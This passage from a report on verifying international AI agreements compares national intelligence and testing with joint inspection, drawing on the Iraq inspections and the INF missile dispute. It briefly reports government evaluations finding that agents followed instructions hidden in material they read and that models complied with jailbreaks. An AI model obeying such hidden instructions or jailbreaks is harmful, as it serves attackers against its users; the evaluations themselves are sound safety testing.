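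Spies and hackers can sometimes see inside a facility, but the Oxford Martin report advises against relying on them because their access may end when the target improves its security, and one side may see far more than the other. A government may also have to keep quiet about a violation it knows of, because publishing its proof may reveal how the proof was obtained (the "disclosure dilemma").

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only national intelligence seems likely to work well without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

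A whistleblower can contact a foreign government without anyone's permission, but an effective programme needs help from the country where the whistleblower works. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the state to silence employees.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If 287 people knew of a secret training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%, and a careful government would choose the 20 most loyal. AI may also take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

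| Claim to check | One government alone | With the other side's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A released model has a dangerous ability | Can test the model directly | The developer can help testers do a more thorough job |
| A known data centre is about the size its owner declares | Can estimate from satellite images and public records | Inspectors can count the chips |
| No hidden data centres exist | May find one, but cannot rule out others | Inspectors can compare chip sales with chips they have seen |
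| A known data centre did no undeclared training | Needs a leak, a spy or a hack | Inspectors can use logs, sensors and reruns of declared work |
| An unreleased model passed its safety tests | Needs a leak, a spy or a hack | Inspectors can repeat the tests on the same model |

The Oxford Martin report concludes that a state using only its own methods cannot reliably verify that others are following rules on AI development and use, though those methods can help it catch false declarations. Even with cooperation, the report rates rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. There is some demand for that effort. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo.

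Earlier arms agreements could do without inspectors when they covered things that were easy to see. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century did not need them because nobody could hide a fleet under construction. Until the missile treaty of 1987, each government also checked compliance with every nuclear weapons agreement on its own. As a result, the agreements left out whatever governments could not see. In 1963, for example, negotiators failed to agree a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that excluded underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement without inspectors would probably have a similar gap. It could limit the number and size of data centres, but not what operators train in them.

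### National tests of foreign models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them.

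The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

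CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable from China when it was released, but still behind the leading American models. The model's answers were also much more censored in Chinese than in English.

Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses in an open model as a threat to national security. This criticism is hard to dismiss because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, and the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private benchmarks, although anyone can run the public tests on the published weights. The results may still be correct, but a foreign government would have good reason to check them before relying on them.

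CAISI also sees American models earlier than Chinese ones. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the Trump administration became more willing to oversee models after April 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos model posed too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. This led to the June executive order, which provides for a month of access before release, on a voluntary basis. CAISI normally gets access to a Chinese model only when it is released to the public.

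The UK's AI Security Institute focuses more on industry-wide trends. In December 2025, it reported on more than 30 models it had tested over two years. Models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These results are useful for setting safety rules, but they do not show whether a particular company broke one.

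CAISI's reported budget is about $15 million, while the British institute's is nearly $90 million. If senior engineers at the leading developers earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year, CAISI's entire budget would pay for between 5 and 30 of them, and the institute's for between 30 and 180. These figures understate what either country could do, because intelligence agencies and government laboratories would also contribute to a serious assessment of a rival. Even so, the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, appears to spend surprisingly little on its main testing centre.

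China still lacks a central body for testing frontier models. Scholars at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutions set up a joint safety research network in February 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. It can share methods but cannot order a company to open its models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) points out that technical research on frontier AI safety is also newer in China than in the United States.

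Carnegie proposes that the two countries each build up their own safety capacity and share information on emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Unofficial meetings of experts could cover the less sensitive subjects. This kind of cooperation would be much easier to arrange than joint inspection and would improve both governments' national assessments, but it would not give either government access to the other's data centres.

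### Iraq: national claims against inspectors' reports

In December 1998, UN weapons inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British air strikes and did not return for almost four years. Foreign governments had to judge Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes from satellite images, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges.

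The UN Security Council voted unanimously that November to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned on the 27th. Hans Blix led the UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, investigated the nuclear claims.

On 5 February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his government's case to the UN Security Council. He showed satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, who was in contact with German intelligence and whom the CIA had not questioned. The defector later admitted he had made it up.

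The inspectors could check some of the other claims. On 14 February, Blix told the Council that Powell had compared two photographs of a munitions site taken several weeks apart, and that the movements they showed could just as easily have been routine as an attempt to hide banned weapons. On 7 March, ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably for rockets. He also said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which the agency had received only a month earlier, were not authentic.

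The inspectors also found a real violation. One type of Iraqi missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and the inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

However, the inspectors could not say that Iraq had no banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of its old weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not account for large quantities of chemical agents and anthrax. Saddam's obstruction of earlier inspectors also looked like guilt, but *Verification for International AI Governance* attributes it to his fear that the inspectors would expose his security services and help foreign powers attack his regime.

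Blix said the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the United States, Britain and their allies invaded two days later. American investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

A national assessment of AI could go wrong in the same way. Analysts who already believe that a rival is hiding a training run may treat a new power line or a missing log as confirmation, and nobody outside their own government can question the source. The inspectors in Iraq also had incomplete information, but they could visit sites, examine documents and discard claims that the evidence did not support. They were better placed to establish the facts, but they could not stop governments that had decided to act on their own conclusions.

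### The missile treaty: a dispute the joint commission could not settle

The United States appears to have been right that Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and each side then relied on its own national technical means.

From the late 2000s, American intelligence agencies watched Russia test a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was not intended for use on land. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

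An AI developer could similarly divide up prohibited work, for example by splitting a training run between two data centres so that each part stays below the limit. An outside government would then have to show that both parts belonged to the same model.

The United States raised the missile privately with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. It gave few details at first, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied that any such missile existed until American officials published its name in late 2017, then said its range was less than 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

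The treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission, discussed the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017. It had no independent staff to examine the missile and no power to decide who was right, so the two delegations repeated their governments' positions.

NATO's members jointly endorsed the American finding in December 2018, more than four years after the United States announced it. In January 2019, Russia displayed parts of the missile system near Moscow, but American officials stayed away because a display on the ground could not prove the missile's range. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

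A neutral inspectorate might not have changed Russia's behaviour, but better data could have narrowed the disagreement. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange almost all the data their long-range missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. If Russia had shared such data for the 9M729, both governments could have calculated the missile's range from the same numbers, and the United States would not have had to reveal how it watched the tests.

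### When both powers hold the same inspection data

Article X(4) of the draft agreement would give the United States and China a common record. Each would run its own verification effort, using the unfiltered information that the Coalition Technical Body must give both. The drafters expect both powers to insist on doing their own analysis, and want the extra assurance of checking everything more than once.

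Having two suspicious governments check its work would strengthen the technical body in some respects. Its staff would know to expect the scrutiny, and neither government could claim that inspectors had hidden something from it. Forged evidence like the Niger documents would also be easier to expose, because the accused government could examine it.

But the Council's determinations would matter less to its two founding members. Each would have reached its own view before the Council met, and Article XII would let it act on that view, even by force. The Council would still need a determination to apply its own remedies, and the determination would inform smaller countries that lack the data. Since either power could veto a determination against itself, most serious disputes between them would probably depend on their separate judgements. The joint body would then be useful mainly as a source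 of facts that both sides accept, which is a smaller role than the draft gives it. Neither the Iraq inspectors nor the missile commission achieved even this smaller role.

#### Whistleblowers and secret intelligence

But the clause goes too far, because "all information" would include whistleblowers' reports and intelligence from governments. Another part of Article X requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret run would still have reason to fear that the report would go straight to Beijing. American agencies would be reluctant to submit a secret satellite image if China would receive a copy. The technical body would need both kinds of information, because the draft does not give it an intelligence service.

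Exempting the identities of sources, and intelligence whose owner has not agreed to release it, would solve most of this problem. The exemption should not cover anything inspectors measure themselves, because either government could then use it to hide the evidence that matters most.

Secret intelligence can still lead to evidence both sides can see. In 1992, the IAEA's own samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993, the agency's Board saw American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the non-proliferation treaty. Inspectors never got into the two sites, but their demand was more credible because it did not depend on American intelligence alone.

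#### What the raw data would need to include

Shared data would be most useful in its original form, since a summary already contains someone's judgement. For an AI inspection, the original data would include meter readings, logs, interview recordings, and the exact questions and answers from model tests.

Both governments would also need to know that nobody had altered the data. The Oxford Martin report describes cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that an operator calculates from a file and hands over at the time. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use the string to check that it is the original. Each government could hold a string for every day's logs and ask for the logs only in a dispute. In the power-use case, the strings would show whether the operator had recorded logs for the six missing days. If it had, someone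 must have lost or deleted them. A commitment cannot show whether a log was false when the operator created it, so inspectors would still have to compare the logs with other evidence.

Enough shared evidence can bring together governments that start with different suspicions. In the earlier example, a single positive result left one government 80% sure of a violation and the other only 14%. Further positive results would bring them much closer:

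| Independent positive results | Government that starts at 20% | Government that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 14% |
| Two | 98% | 72% |
| Three | 99.9% | 98% |

These figures assume that both governments accept the tests' error rates. The governments could measure these rates beforehand by trying the tests at sites where both know what the chips have been doing. The results must also be independent, or the two governments could agree on the wrong answer.

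Private evidence would still lead the two governments to different estimates. If American intelligence had an intercepted message that it would not show to China, its estimate would rise while China's stayed the same. Each government could still have its analysts write down how sure they would be from the common data alone. They would do this before seeing the other side's figure, so that neither side could adjust its answer for political reasons. If the two figures were close, the dispute would be about the secret evidence. If they were far apart, the analysts could go through the common data together and find out why.

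### How the two approaches compare

Joint inspectors have much better access to declared sites than a foreign government, which usually has to infer what it can from outside. Inspectors can count chips, question staff and ask for the logs. But they would depend mainly on national intelligence to find hidden sites.

#### Speed and technical skill

National agencies already exist, whereas a third-party inspectorate would take time to set up. The Oxford Martin report estimates that engineers could design, build and deploy some monitoring devices in as little as several months, but that a complete verification system would take a few years. Once inspectors are working, they can be quick. In Iraq, they answered the main nuclear claims in 100 days, while American intelligence took years to establish Russia's missile violation from a distance. However, a government that obtained a clear message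 about a secret training run could still reach its conclusion faster than any inspectorate.

A national team can recruit from its own country's AI companies and work in one language under one set of security rules. A joint team would combine American and Chinese expertise, which should help it recognise unfamiliar methods, but its members would have to agree on which tests to use. The Oxford Martin report advises governments to keep parts of their own test suites secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. If a joint body showed every test to both governments in advance, developers in the two countries might learn how to pass.

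#### Vetoes and secrets

No foreign government can veto a national assessment, but the leaders of the country that made it decide when to disclose it. The United States kept its accusation about the Russian missile private for fourteen months. A joint finding would be harder to keep private, but under the draft agreement the accused power could prevent the Council from acting on it.

How much secret information an assessment exposes depends on its method. Tests of a released model expose very little beyond what the developer has already made available. Espionage exposes whatever the spies can reach, and the target cannot control what they take. Joint inspection would open more records, but governments could agree in advance on how inspectors handle them.

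Both sides could inspect, guard and monitor a data centre in a neutral country. A developer would bring its model there and inspectors would bring their tests, but only the results would leave. If a human had to examine the material, the Oxford Martin report suggests that the examiner give only a yes or no for each judgement. The examiner might then be banned for several years from working for any government or leading AI company. Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine their source code in secure facilities, which provides some precedent for controlled access. But the report acknowledges that such a data centre has security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The employment ban would also make it harder to recruit good examiners.

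#### Credibility with other countries

Countries outside an agreement between the United States and China have little reason to accept either power's word about the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries might still trust each power to check the other, because each would want to catch the other cheating. This is reasonable when one side is cheating secretly, but it fails if both sides decide to overlook each other's violations, which they might do to avoid a confrontation. Smaller countries would need an independent source of information to notice that.

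A finding signed by inspectors from both powers would be more persuasive than either government's claim. A neutral staff would also help, though it would lack the intelligence that a great power can gather. Baker and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

National assessments could become more credible without a treaty. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong of Tsinghua University, calls for safety tests that others can repeat and records that reveal any tampering. CAISI could make its tests easier to repeat by publishing more of the questions some time after each evaluation. Researchers elsewhere could then run them on the same model weights, though developers could also train later models on them.

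The table compares a single government with a joint body that has inspection rights and its own technical staff.

| Test | One government alone | Joint body | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sites and records | Can test released models and observe large sites from outside | Can enter declared sites and read logs, but needs leads to find hidden ones | Joint body, except for finding hidden sites |
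| Speed | Can start now, but may take years to establish what happened | Takes months or years to set up, then can check claims quickly | National at first; joint body at declared sites once it is running |
| Technical skill | Can use its own companies' experts and secret tests | Can combine both countries' expertise, but must agree on tests | Depends on recruitment |
| Freedom from a veto | No foreign veto, though its own leaders can withhold the result | Depends on voting rules; the draft agreement lets either founding power block action | National |
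| Protection of secrets | Tests of released models reveal little; spying has no agreed limits | Opens more records, under rules the inspected party has accepted | National for released models; joint body for internal records |
| Credibility with states that did not take part | Low, unless others can repeat the tests | Higher, especially if rival inspectors agree | Joint body |
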